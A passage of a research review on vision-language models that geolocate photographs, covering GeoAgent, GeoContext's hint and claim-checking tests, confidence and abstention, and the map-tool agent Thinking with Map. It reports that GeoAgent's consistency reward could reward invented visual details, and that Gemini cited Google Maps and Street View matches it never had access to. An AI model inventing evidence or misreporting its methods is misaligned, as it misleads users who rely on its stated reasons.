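Zhou and colleagues made their check more specific in HoloGeo by requiring the model to draw boxes around its evidence and rewarding it more when the boxes overlap those in a reference set. Overlap shows that the model marked the right part of the picture, but not that this part influenced its answer. They also compared maps of the regions that influenced different models. HoloGeo's attention looked more evenly spread, but these were also selected pictures.

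In *GeoAgent*, Jin and colleagues first trained their model on 10,000 explanations from geography experts, experienced players and public game guides, which GPT-4o had put into a standard format. They then added a consistency reward, which depends on whether a second language model, the consistency agent, infers the correct country, region and precise place from the explanation without its conclusion. Very short explanations receive a lower reward, so that the model cannot simply write the answer in place of the reasoning.

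This reward encourages explanations that lead to their conclusions, whether or not the explanations are true, because the consistency agent cannot see the picture. An invented sign reading "Zolotonosha" would let the agent identify Ukraine, while an accurate description of a muddy road and birch trees might not be enough. When the model already recognises the country, inventing a distinctive detail could be the easiest way to earn the reward.

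The consistency reward had a small effect on accuracy. On 3,000 street scenes, adding it raised accuracy within 25 km from 14.69% to 15.69%, a gain of 30 photographs, and accuracy within 750 km from 60.20% to 60.37%. Another table in the paper gives 15.36% for the finished model within 25 km, which would reduce the gain to 20 photographs. The model was worse when trained with the consistency reward but without the accuracy rewards than it had been after the first stage of training. Jin and colleagues show examples of more complete and consistent explanations but do not report how many of the details described were in the photographs.

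*Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores GLOBE against *GeoRC*'s expert chains. GLOBE's precision, recall and F1 were relatively low, which the paper attributes to "right-answer-wrong-logic" cases. The paper's own system, GeoSkill, retrieves geographic rules from a structured library while it reasons. It reached a recall of 63.18, close to the 65.4 that the experts scored against each other. But a library of rules also makes it easy to mention many kinds of cue, and recall does not penalize mentioning cues that are not in the picture.

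## Repeated hints and false confirmations: GeoContext

People who ask a chatbot about a photograph often say roughly where they took it. *GeoContext*, which Yifan Zhang and Kai Wang published in September 2026, measures how models use that information. The idea came from a trip on which one of them photographed a building and asked a model what it was. The model named a more famous building a few hundred metres away, an answer that most tests of image geolocation would count as a success.

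Zhang and Wang tested models on two tasks, using street-level photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities. In the first, the user adds a hint, "I took this photo near X", and the model must name the city, neighbourhood and building. X is a real place between 0.5 and 6 km from where the photo was taken, so the hint is true but rough. In the second, the model must say whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The models were Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL, 235B and 8B.

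All the sites are in the dense, walkable centres of cities popular with tourists, and all the prompts are in English. The researchers left out San Jose, California, because its neighbourhoods are so spread out that "near" depends on driving time. The results may not hold in spread-out cities or in other languages.

### Repeating the hint

The hints came from Wikidata, an open database that includes places. A language model that never received the photographs rated how often people would use each place to say where they are, not how famous it is. In San Jose, Rosicrucian Park gets more Wikipedia page views than the Municipal Rose Garden, but Zhang and Wang describe the park as a curiosity museum that nobody navigates by. The hints for each site covered three distance bands and three levels of this rating.

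Models named the hint as their answer 24.6% of the time. The rate was 27.4% for hints 0.5 to 1.5 km away, 22.1% for those 1.5 to 3 km away and 24.6% for those 3 to 6 km away. It was nearly the same for places that almost nobody navigates by (22.9%) and places that everybody navigates by (24.4%). The rate varied more between models, from 12.2% for Gemini to 42.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The prompt doesn't give the distance to the hint, so Zhang and Wang don't blame the models for ignoring that distance. But they think a model could judge from a place's name how commonly people navigate by it, and should rely less on obscure places. This is debatable, because someone who mentions a little-known chapel is probably close to it, while a central station might be mentioned from several streets away. Also, few people in a dense city would call a place 5 km away "near", so a model that answers close to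 the hint may be taking the word in its usual sense.

The answer format probably makes models repeat the hint more often. The main results use the format without an "unknown" option, which cut the share of answers naming no building from 43.6% to 1.6%. A model that cannot identify the scene must then produce some name, and the hint is the only name in the prompt. Zhang and Wang suggest this explanation but did not test it.

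### Answers as far off as the hint

The next measure divides the distance error by the distance from the true location to the hint. Suppose a user photographs a bakery and mentions a station 2 km away. A model that answers with the station is 2 km off, so its ratio is 1. A model that ignores the station and names a street 500 metres from the bakery has a ratio of 0.25.

Zhang and Wang split the sites by how well the models did without any hint. They called 44 sites "legible" because at least half of the answers given without a hint were within 1 km of the true location, and they called the other 65 "illegible". An illegible photograph could be a sharp picture of an ordinary street that the models do not recognise.

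| Median ratio of error to hint distance | Hint 0.5–1.5 km away | 1.5–3 km | 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible sites | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Legible sites | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

At illegible sites, the typical answer is as far from the truth as the hint is (a median ratio of 1.00). Models named the hint in 29.6% of answers at these sites and 18.6% at legible ones. Zhang and Wang conclude that "the answer is the hint", but the median can be 1.00 even if most answers don't repeat the hint. For example, if three of ten answers repeat the hint, four are closer to the truth and three are further away, the median ratio is still 1.00.

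Some of the other answers may also depend on the hint, for example by naming the neighbourhood around it. A regression on all the answers found that errors grew as the hint moved further away. On a scale where 0% means ignoring the hint and 100% means always repeating it, the models scored 57% for illegible sites and 37% for legible ones.

The pattern doesn't require any special trust in the user. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage of text that supported different answers. Blurring the image moved the models towards the text, and replacing words in the passage at random moved them towards the image. A simple formula predicted the balance:

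log odds of the text's answer = *β*ₜ × evidence from text + *β*ᵥ × evidence from image + prior log odds

The two *β* values are weights that stay fixed for each model and type of question. Barua and colleagues fitted them on cases where at most one source was degraded. In cases where both sources were degraded, the formula then explained 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model.

Suppose both weights are 1 and the model starts with no preference. If a hint favours the station by 4 to 1 and a clear picture favours another district by 20 to 1, the combined odds favour the other district by 5 to 1. If the picture is less informative and favours that district by only 2 to 1, the combined odds favour the station by 2 to 1, although the hint has the same weight as before. It is therefore reasonable to rely on a hint when the picture provides little information, but it is an error to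 turn "somewhere around the station" into a particular building.

### Whether a rough hint helps

At first, three of the five models appeared less accurate at legible sites with a nearby hint than with none. Much of this apparent drop came from how the sites were sorted. A typical site was classified from only five answers, so some sites counted as legible because of lucky guesses. Those same guesses then inflated the no-hint score used for comparison.

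Zhang and Wang corrected for this by using a random half of the unhinted answers to classify the sites and the other half to measure accuracy, over 200 random splits. After the correction, only Gemini was still clearly less accurate at legible sites when given a nearby hint, by 8.4 percentage points.

That comparison covers only hints up to 1.5 km away, and repeating a hint less than 1 km away counts as a correct answer. At illegible sites, Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 7.9% of the time without a hint and 29.8% with a hint from the nearest band. The gain disappeared with hints from the two further bands (7.4% and 7.3%), where repeating the hint no longer counts as correct.

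More distant hints probably lowered scores. At legible sites, all five models scored about 15 to 28 points lower with a hint 3 to 6 km away than with none. The sorting problem also exaggerates these gaps, but correcting it for nearby hints changed the results by only 3 to 12 points, too little to explain any model's drop.

### A warning and a checklist

The first remedy was to add a warning to the prompt that the user's location "may be inaccurate, or may refer to a different nearby area", with an instruction to rely mainly on the picture. Zhang and Wang compared 8,215 pairs of answers that differed only in whether the prompt included this text.

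The warning reduced repetition of the hint from 29.4% to 21.0% at illegible sites and from 18.7% to 12.6% at legible ones. Accuracy rose by 3.94 points at legible sites, from 55.2% to 59.2%. At illegible sites it changed by 0.46 points, which could easily be chance. Telling a model to trust the hint less improves accuracy only if the image contains better evidence of the location.

At legible sites, the gain was 1.5 points for the nearest hints and 6.0 points for the furthest, which is consistent with distant hints doing the most damage. The gain also varied by model, from 0.38 points for Haiku to 6.54 for Qwen3-VL-235B. But answers became somewhat less precise, and the share that could be placed at the level of a building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%.

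The second remedy was a checklist that required the model to describe the infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script and terrain in the picture, or write "not visible", before answering. The categories came from *GeoRC*'s expert explanations. Three models completed the list almost every time, but across 2,538 pairs from 18 sites their accuracy changed by 0.00 points at illegible sites and 1.04 points at legible ones. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, though the test at legible sites was too small to rule out a gain of about 3 points.

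Zhang and Wang argue that a checklist can only reorganise evidence the model has already extracted. The checklist's design may also have limited its effect. It asked for the script of any text, such as Latin or Cyrillic, but told the model not to report the wording, which is often the best evidence in a city street. Li, Yu and colleagues measured the effect of text in IMAGEO-Bench, the benchmark behind *From Pixels to Places*, by masking it in street scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city in 48.8% of scenes with the text visible and 21.0% with it masked, and its median error rose from 2.6 to 110.6 km. A checklist that asked which other places a sign could fit would be a closer test of the namesake problem.

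### When scoring creates the error

Answers to the first task are names, so Zhang and Wang had to convert each one into coordinates before measuring its error. They looked up the building in Wikidata first. If that failed, they tried the neighbourhood, and then the city.

The scoring software faces the same namesake problem. If a model answers "Soho" for a street in New York, the software must determine whether that means the London district or the New York one. Using the true city would count a wrong answer as right, so the researchers used the city in the model's answer instead. For the barber's shop in Springfield, Massachusetts, the equivalent mistake would be to read every answer of "Springfield" as the one in Massachusetts, which would hide the error the test was meant to find.

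Even with this precaution, they found four faults:

- **Extra words in brackets.** The software could find "Shibuya", a district of Tokyo, but not "Shibuya (Miyamasuzaka)". It used the centre of the city instead and reported a believable error of 3.42 km.
- **Long streets.** Meiji-dōri is an avenue that runs through several districts of Tokyo, so a single point cannot represent it. The answer "Meiji-dōri, Shibuya" was right and "Meiji-dōri, Harajuku" was wrong, but both received the same coordinates.
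- **Matches in the wrong part of the world.** When the software found nothing near the stated city, it chose the best-known place of that name anywhere. One answer that it could not check received an error of 16,609 km. Treating such matches as failures cut the number of errors over 1,000 km from 976 to 459.
- **City centres that counted as correct.** The point for Paris was 0.761 km from one of the sites, so any answer that got no further than "Paris" was within 1 km. This raised accuracy at that site by 20.7 points and hid a real drop.

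Together, these faults had reversed the study's main result. The averages had looked plausible, and the researchers found the problem only by reading individual answers. After the corrections, the share of answers that the software could place only at city level fell from 51.0% to 9.0%, and those answers no longer count as correct.

A second map database would have fixed little. Of 100 names that Wikidata could not resolve, Nominatim, which searches OpenStreetMap, found 15. Some of the rest were bank chains with thousands of branches, so no database could give a single location for them. Tests that ask the model for coordinates avoid these faults, but a wrong answer could mean either that the model chose the wrong place or that it chose the right place and recalled the wrong coordinates.

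### Checking a claimed location

For the second task, Zhang and Wang directly compared the camera's recorded position with the Wikidata coordinates of the claimed place. Their example of a practical use is a delivery company that asks a driver to photograph the drop-off. The five models gave 6,270 answers about 100 photographs. Some claims were true, and the rest named places between 150 metres and 6 km away.

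The share of correct answers is a poor measure here because it depends on how many claims are false. If half the claims were false, the models' results imply that Gemini would be right 79% of the time and Opus 5 67%. If 80% were false, Gemini would be right 71% of the time and Opus 5 79%, while a program that rejected every claim would be right 80% of the time.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from the general tendency to say yes. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true claims that a model accepts. The false-acceptance rate, *F*, is the share of false claims that it accepts. The sensitivity is:

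*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts true and false claims equally often has a *d*′ of 0. One that accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1, the study's minimum for usable discrimination.

Gemini accepted 93.5% of true claims, and *z*(0.935) is about 1.51. Its *d*′ for places 150 to 300 metres away was 0.68, so *z*(*F*) must be about 1.51 − 0.68 = 0.83. That corresponds to a false-acceptance rate of roughly 80%. The same calculation gives the other false-acceptance rates in this table:

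| Model | True claims accepted | *d*′, 150–300 m | False claims accepted, 150–300 m | *d*′, 3–6 km | False claims accepted, 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 0.68 | 80% | 2.36 | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 0.22 | 72% | 0.82 | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 0.24 | 62% | 1.07 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 0.32 | 35% | 1.95 | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 0.51 | 26% | 1.13 | 10% |

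No model reaches a *d*′ of 1 for places 150 to 300 metres away. Gemini first reaches it for places at least 300 metres away, Opus 5 at 700 metres and the two Qwen models at 3 km, while Haiku never reaches it.

Stricter models catch more false claims mainly by rejecting more claims of every kind. Suppose that, of 1,000 drivers, 100 stop one street away from the right address and 900 stop in the right place. Gemini would approve about 80 of the wrong stops and reject about 60 of the correct ones. Opus 5 would approve only about 35 of the wrong stops but reject about 475 of the correct ones.

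A "yes" from Gemini is therefore weak evidence when the alternative is one street away. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.935/0.80, or about 1.2, so a 50% chance becomes 54%. When the alternative is 3 to 6 km away, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.7, and a 50% chance becomes 82%.

The nearest band may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Wikidata gives each place a single point, even if it is a large park, so someone standing inside the park but 200 metres from that point would count as being in the wrong place. As with the long-street problem, some reasonable acceptances would then count as errors.

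Two further checks tested whether the models used the picture at all. When the researchers replaced each photograph with one from another continent, the models accepted 5.0% of claims, though Haiku accepted 18.1%. With a plain grey image, no model accepted any. These results don't cover the Springfield case, where the wrong town is 1,450 km away but in the same country and may have very similar streets. The false claims in the main test were off by at most 6 km.

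Before running the test, Zhang and Wang decided to call it informative if *d*′ was below 0.5 in the nearest band and above 1.5 in the furthest. The combined figures were 0.33 and 1.20, so they reported the overall result as inconclusive. Only Opus 5 met both conditions. Gemini scored slightly too high in the nearest band, and the other three models scored too low in the furthest. The inconclusive result concerns the size of the contrast between near and far places, and doesn't change the finding that every model did poorly at 150 to 300 metres.

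Other evidence can test a claim without the place being recognised. Zhang and Wang note that in 2018 Xiaopeng Li and colleagues compared shadows in photographs with the sun's position at the claimed time and place, and flagged 91.5% of the falsified ones. This method can expose a claim that gives the wrong country or hour, but not one that is off by a street, because the sun's position is practically the same there.

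### What stated confidence reveals

A false acceptance does less harm if the model reports low confidence, because a person can then review the case. Across the five models, 83.8% of false acceptances had a stated confidence of 0.8 or higher. The median stated confidence was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones.

| Model | False acceptances stated at 0.8 or higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100.0% |
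| Qwen3-VL-235B | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.8% |

Ignoring every acceptance with confidence below 0.8 would remove about nine in ten of Opus 5's false acceptances and almost none of Gemini's. But the paper doesn't report what share of Opus 5's correct acceptances fall below 0.8. If Opus 5's confidence is just as low when it is right, the same threshold would discard most of its correct acceptances too.

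In IMAGEO-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more confident than o3, although their errors were similar. Li, Yu and colleagues published Gemini's answer for a picture of a sign for the Porter Center for Sleep Medicine in Portage, Indiana. Gemini placed it at an address in Valparaiso, about 13 km away, with a confidence rating of 5 out of 5. Its answer cited an exact match in Google Maps and Street View, although the models had no access to either.

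In another example, a chain ice-cream shop and a chain bakery stood side by side in Tampa, Florida, with the street number 17519 on a pillar. Gemini's output described this combination as unique enough to search for. A search would have been a good way to rule out other locations, since few places have both chains at that number. The model gave an address without searching. The address was about 90 km away in Winter Garden, with the same street number and again a confidence of 5.

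In the samples, o3 gave several of its wrong answers a confidence rating of 2, including Potsdam for a street in Hildesheim, Germany, and Fort Worth for an office in Biloxi, Mississippi. But its ratings were not always a useful warning. In one case it correctly described Philadelphia's City Hall, then gave an address in Honolulu with a confidence of 4. Because these examples were selected, they cannot show how often either model was overconfident. The prompt's worked example, the Empire State Building, had a rating of 5, which may have encouraged high ratings.

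A single confidence rating also has to cover parts of an answer that deserve different levels of confidence. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,455 photographs chosen to have few landmarks or signs. The strongest models named the right country for up to 77.59% of them, yet their median error was about 890 km. A model could have good reason to be sure of the country but almost no basis for its coordinates.

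Asking the model to reason first may not make its confidence rating more reliable. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and compared the confidence ratings that followed. The ratings for what the model had seen stayed nearly the same in about 64% to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, that share rose to 70% to 79%, so the ratings depended even less on the reasoning.

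Models can also remain confident when they cannot make out the object in an image. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an object from four options. With visibility down to about 2 metres, the models did no better than chance, yet three of them stated an average confidence of 90% to 100%. Asking the models for a low number when the image was unclear did not solve the problem.

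### Letting the model decline

Giving the models an explicit way to decline worked better in the same experiment, but the wording mattered. At a visibility of about 8 metres, four of the models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% to 97% of questions. When the option was "I don't know", the rate for one of them fell from 85% to 53%. The fifth model chose the longer wording for 96% of perfectly clear pictures, so a high abstention rate doesn't always reflect good judgement.

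The form of the question mattered even more. On yes-or-no questions, the same four models chose the longer wording at most 10% of the time at that visibility. Given a blank image, they almost always answered "no", often with near-total confidence. The models in *GeoContext* likewise rejected every claim about a grey image. The *GeoContext* prompt required a yes or a no. The results from Fauzan and Surya suggest that adding a third option might change little, at least for small models.

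Abstention also has a downside, which grows with the number of answerable questions the model gives up. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents explore Street View scenes without web access and answer "I do not know". On 80 scenes, Grok 4.3 averaged 4,419 points out of 5,000 when it gave a location, while GPT-5.4 answered every time and averaged 4,221. But each abstention scored 0, so Grok averaged only 1,547 over all 80 scenes. These averages imply that it answered just 28 of them.

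Mao and colleagues describe these abstentions as failures to commit, because any guess scores above zero under their system. SpotAgent's reward similarly never favours a refusal. Someone acting on the location might find 28 fairly reliable answers more useful than 80 mixed ones. But the scores don't show whether Grok abstained wisely. It may have answered only the easy scenes, where GPT-5.4 might have done just as well, and it may have declined many that it could have placed.

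A model held to a strict error limit can end up answering few questions. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied claims about whether an object was in a picture, half of them false. To keep errors below 5% of the claims it asserted, a filter based on the model's own probabilities had to decline more than 80% of all claims. The study did not cover geolocation, but the same trade-off would apply to a service that reported only locations it was almost sure of.

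Xu and colleagues recovered some of the lost answers by having the model examine enlarged parts of the picture before declining. On captions written by a model, with errors held below 10%, the share of claims it could keep rose from 24% to 34%. The method kept each claim's highest score from any view, so extra views could raise a score but never lower it, and they raised the scores of false claims as well as true ones. The original threshold then let too many errors through, so the researchers had to set it using the scores after the extra views.

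## Checking candidate places on a map: Thinking with Map

A map can show a model how many shops have the name on a sign, whereas enlarging part of the photograph can only make the sign easier to read. In *Thinking with Map* (January 2026), Ji, Wang and colleagues gave a model a set of map tools and trained it to use them. The researchers are from Xiamen University, the Southern University of Science and Technology and AMAP, Alibaba's map service.

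A web search matches the words of a query, so its results tend to be about whatever place the query named. A map search returns entries with positions, so it can show whether a given town has a shop with the name in the picture, which businesses stand beside it, and whether the streets meet as they do in the picture. The neighbouring businesses are especially useful because several Springfields might have a Springfield Barbers, but they are unlikely to have the same bakery next door.

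### The loop

The agent has six tools. One enlarges part of the photograph. Three search the map's points of interest, which are its entries for shops and other places. Of these, one suggests completions for a partial name, one lists entries that match a keyword, and one returns the details of a single entry. Of the last two tools, one returns a street map and the other a satellite image, each centred on a chosen point. The map data come from both AMAP and Google Maps because map services differ in the regions they cover.

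The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It proposes a place that would explain a cue.
2. It queries the map about that place.
3. It compares the result with the picture and with earlier results.
4. It keeps or drops the candidate, then either starts again or answers.

Ji and colleagues write the record of a run as *s*ₜ = {(τ₀, α₀, *o*₀), …, (τₜ, αₜ, *o*ₜ)}, where τ is a hypothesis, α a tool call and *o* the result. The record updates a pool of candidates, *C*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*C*ₜ, *s*ₜ). This pool is implicit, since no program stores it and the prompt has no instruction to write it down. A run in which the model considers one barber's shop therefore has the same format as a run in which it compares four. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a best guess if the model can't narrow the location down.

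### Which queries test the guess

As an invented example, suppose a wider photograph of the barber's shop in Springfield, Massachusetts, also shows a bakery called Rossi's next door and a T-junction outside, but the telephone number is too small to read. An agent with these tools might run the queries below.

| Query | Result | Discriminating? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "Springfield Barbers" | Entries in Massachusetts, Illinois and Missouri | Partly: Ohio becomes less likely |
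| Details of the Illinois entry | An address and opening hours | No: any of the shops would have these |
| Satellite picture of the Illinois entry | Low buildings and parked cars | No: this fits every candidate |
| Street map around each entry | T-junctions in Massachusetts and Missouri, a straight road in Illinois | Yes: Illinois drops out |
| Search for "Rossi's" near both remaining entries | A bakery beside the Massachusetts shop only | Yes: Missouri drops out |

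An agent that stopped after the third query could answer Illinois and cite three real map results, even though none of them favoured Illinois over Massachusetts. The last two queries worked because the agent ran them on every remaining candidate.

A program can enforce part of this. The agent in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) looks up the businesses within 500 metres of its candidates. In one case with unclear text, it collected evidence for both Johannesburg and Pretoria. But it is prompted to judge whether a single candidate is "self-consistent" with the picture and the tool results, and two similar districts could both pass.

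The comparison with the picture also depends on how well the model perceives details and judges whether they match. *GeoContext* found that models are poor at rejecting a claimed location one street away, so checking a street map may not prevent an error when the map nearly fits the picture.

### Training with the tools switched on

Ji and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that could already call tools, so they skipped the imitation stage that SpotAgent needed and went straight to reinforcement learning. The model made 16 attempts per photograph, with up to eight turns in each. An answer within 500 metres earned a reward of 1. The reward fell in steps to 0.2 for errors of 25 to 200 km, 0.1 for 200 to 750 km, and 0 beyond that.

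Unlike SpotAgent, Thinking with Map kept its tools available at this stage, so training could reinforce queries that led to the right place. But its reward depended only on distance, as SpotAgent's did.

In the last stage, after training, the agent makes two or four independent attempts at the same photograph. A second model, the judge, receives the photograph and the records of all the attempts, and gives the final location. Ji and colleagues chose this over one longer run because long runs overload the model's context and add little benefit. Their usual judge was Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a much larger model than the agent.

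### Benchmarks and results

For their main test, the researchers built MAPBench from 5,000 photographs of streets and shopfronts in 20 Chinese cities, half for training and half for testing. They called a test photograph easy if at least two of GPT-5, o3 and Qwen3-VL-235B placed it within 10 km, and hard otherwise. Those three models therefore score low on the 1,901 hard photographs partly because of how "hard" was defined. The table avoids this problem by combining the easy and hard photographs, weighted by number. Another test used 902 pictures from IMAGEO-2, a set of pictures that people uploaded to business entries on Google Maps.

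| System | MAPBench, 500 m | 25 km | 750 km | IMAGEO-2, 500 m | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, no tools | 1.1% | 28.0% | 60.1% | 1.1% | 13.0% | 65.8% |
| With map tools | 16.2% | 28.1% | 44.6% | 17.8% | 23.7% | 47.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 43.1% | 72.6% | 18.6% | 27.2% | 72.4% |
| With four attempts and a judge | 22.1% | 45.8% | 74.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% | 75.7% |
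| GPT-5, no map | 2.2% | 28.4% | 59.0% | 11.1% | 32.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with Google Search and Maps | 8.0% | 41.9% | 73.8% | 16.3% | 37.0% | 62.7% |

The finished agent places more photographs within 500 metres of their true location than Gemini 3 Pro does on both tests, with a wider margin in China than elsewhere. On IMAGEO-2, Gemini and GPT-5 without any map both place more photographs within 25 km than the agent does. Google probably covers Chinese businesses less thoroughly than AMAP, which would partly explain why Gemini does worse on MAPBench.

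The paper also reports a large lead on GeoBench, a set of photographs, panoramas and satellite images. The finished agent placed 57.9% within 500 metres, compared with 37.8% for Gemini. These two figures seem to come from different sets of pictures. The percentages for Gemini, GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen model are all consistent with a total of 934 pictures, while those for the finished agent are consistent with 428. Ji and colleagues say they used all 1,132 pictures and don't mention using different sets. If the 428 were easier than the rest, the lead could be much smaller when the systems are compared on the same pictures.

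Gemini was the only large commercial model with access to a map. The comparison includes no Claude model, and it predates Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's Mythos models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4. A newer model with the same map tools might do considerably better than any system in the table.

### What each part adds

On MAPBench, the map tools alone raised accuracy within 500 metres by 15 percentage points and left accuracy within 25 km unchanged. They seem to have helped the model find a more precise location when it had already guessed the right city, but not to choose the city. Accuracy within 750 km fell by more than 15 points. SpotAgent showed the same pattern when it gained a geocoder alongside zoom. Ji and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong search results that pulled the model away from a reasonable first guess. On IMAGEO-2, however, accuracy within 25 km rose from 13.0% to 23.7%,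 so the map also helped the model find the right town.

The researchers also tried web search in place of the map:

| Tool | 500 m | 2 km | 10 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 6.7% | 24.3% | 28.0% | 60.1% |
| Zoom | 1.5% | 6.8% | 23.3% | 26.5% | 53.6% |
| Web search | 1.8% | 9.6% | 26.1% | 29.3% | 49.7% |
| Map tools | 16.2% | 18.8% | 25.1% | 28.1% | 44.6% |

Web search did slightly better than the map at 10 and 25 km. The map did better only at short distances, which suggests that it helped mainly because it supplies coordinates, and web pages seldom do.

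Two features of MAPBench may exaggerate the gain within 500 metres. Every photograph centres on an entry in AMAP's database, which the agent also searches. *MAPS* (2026), which describes a system for matching shopfronts to map entries, warns that distances measured this way reflect the map's coordinates and the shared search service, not only the agent's reasoning. Chinese maps also use a coordinate system that shifts points by up to several hundred metres from their GPS positions. Ji and colleagues don't say whether they corrected for this. If they didn't, GPT-5 could name the right shop, give its GPS coordinates and still miss the 500-metre limit. The shift is specific to Chinese maps, so it probably doesn't explain the similar jump on IMAGEO-2. The overlap between the photographs and the search database might, because those pictures come from Google Maps entries and the agent can search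 Google Maps.

Reinforcement learning helped most at the larger distance thresholds, adding 3 points on MAPBench within 500 metres, 15 within 25 km and 28 within 750 km. Some of this gain may come from local knowledge, because more than half of the training photographs came from the same 20 cities as the test. On GeoBench, which supplied no training photographs, the gains were smaller, at 2.8 points within 500 metres and 6.3 within 25 km. The paper reports no version trained without a map, so the improvement could reflect better queries, better first guesses or both.

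Training also did little to increase how often the best of several attempts landed within 500 metres of the correct location. It mostly made the agent more reliable at finding places it could already find some of the time.

The parallel attempts and the judge added less than 3 percentage points at each distance in the MAPBench table. A judge no larger than the agent did almost as well as the larger judge, scoring 21.7% within 500 metres compared with 22.1%.

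### When every candidate is wrong

If the attempts disagree, the prompt tells the judge to "pick the most evidence-consistent and geographically plausible one" and gives it no option to reject them all. On IMAGEO-2, at least one of four attempts came within 500 metres for only 22.3% of the photographs. For the other 77.7%, the judge had to state a location even though no candidate was that close. Its answer was within 500 metres for 20.5% of photographs, close to the 22.3% possible. The gap was larger at 200 km, where at least one attempt was within range for 53.1% of photographs but the judge's answer was within range for only 46.1%.

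A single attempt located a photograph within 500 metres 18.6% of the time, and at least one of four attempts did so for 22.3% of photographs. If every photograph were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the figure for four attempts would be 1 − 0.814⁴, or about 56%. The attempts therefore largely succeeded and failed on the same photographs, so agreement among them is weak confirmation, even when every record contains real map entries.

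A judge can also improve on the candidates it is given. On GeoBench, GPT-5 as the judge was within 500 metres 63.3% of the time, while always choosing the best of the four candidates would have given only 61.9%. Ji and colleagues suggest that it found better answers in the intermediate steps of the agents' records. Since GPT-5 also received the photograph, it may instead have recognised some of the places itself.

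### What a map cannot settle

A missing entry is weaker evidence than a matching one. Suppose the agent looks for Rossi's beside a candidate barber's shop and finds nothing. If the map lists a share *c* of real businesses, this happens with probability 1 − *c* at the right place and almost always at a wrong one, so the failed search multiplies the candidate's odds by about 1 − *c*. The odds fall to a tenth of their previous value if the map lists 90% of businesses, but only to half if it lists 50%. In the second case, an agent that dropped the candidate would often be dropping the right one.

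Closed and renamed shops cause the same trouble. In early experiments, the researchers noticed that older test photographs showed businesses that had since disappeared, so the current map contradicted the pictures and misled the agent. To avoid this, they built MAPBench from recent photographs of valid entries. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how the agent copes when the map and photograph are from different times, which is common when checking old photographs.

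A search for a coffee chain may return dozens of branches in one city, all with the right name, and only neighbouring places or the street layout can distinguish them. During training, each tool result was limited to 1,024 tokens, roughly a few hundred words, so a long list of branches could be cut off before the right one.

Every photograph in MAPBench has a map entry, so missing entries cannot explain most of the failures. Poor picture quality may explain some, because the paper used low-resolution photographs. Ji and colleagues have since released sharper versions and plan to retire the low-resolution set. Weak map reading probably matters too. They write that the agent's use of maps "still falls far short of human performance", and that they never observed it working out which way the camera faced from the positions of surrounding objects, as people often do.

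### Moving along the street

An agent can also collect more evidence by moving through street imagery. From outside the barber's shop, it could turn round to look for a bus stop or walk to the next street sign. This works in a test that places the agent at the unknown location. With an ordinary photograph, an investigator can't open the surrounding imagery without knowing where the photograph was taken, so they have to propose a place, open the imagery there and compare it with the photograph.

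*Learning to Wander* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces WanderBench for such tests, with 32,741 linked panoramas around 1,047 places on six continents. The paper's method, GeoAoT, has a model guess the location, state what evidence is missing and choose a move, such as turning 30 degrees to the right to bring a sign into view. Street-level accuracy improved for all seven models tested, rising from 52.4% to 60.6% for o3 but by only 0.6 to 3.8 points for the others.

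Zheng and colleagues compared each moving agent with the same model given a single panorama. The extra pictures and turns might have helped even if the agent had moved at random. AI models, including o3, also proposed the places in the benchmark, so it may over-represent places that such models easily recognise.

Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent benefits from choosing its own moves. Their *GeoAgent* is unrelated to the model of the same name by Jin and colleagues. The benchmark covers 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities and allows eight actions, including the final guess. They compared an agent that chose its own moves with one that moved at random, and with the same model given four or eight fixed views.

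| Mean error | Four views | Eight views | Random moves | Own moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 777 km | 740 km | 1,581 km | 900 km |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1,447 km | 1,247 km | 1,565 km | 1,099 km |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2,669 km | 3,092 km | 2,205 km | 1,689 km |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,586 km | 1,593 km | 2,783 km | 1,779 km |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,952 km | 2,603 km | 3,260 km | 2,181 km |

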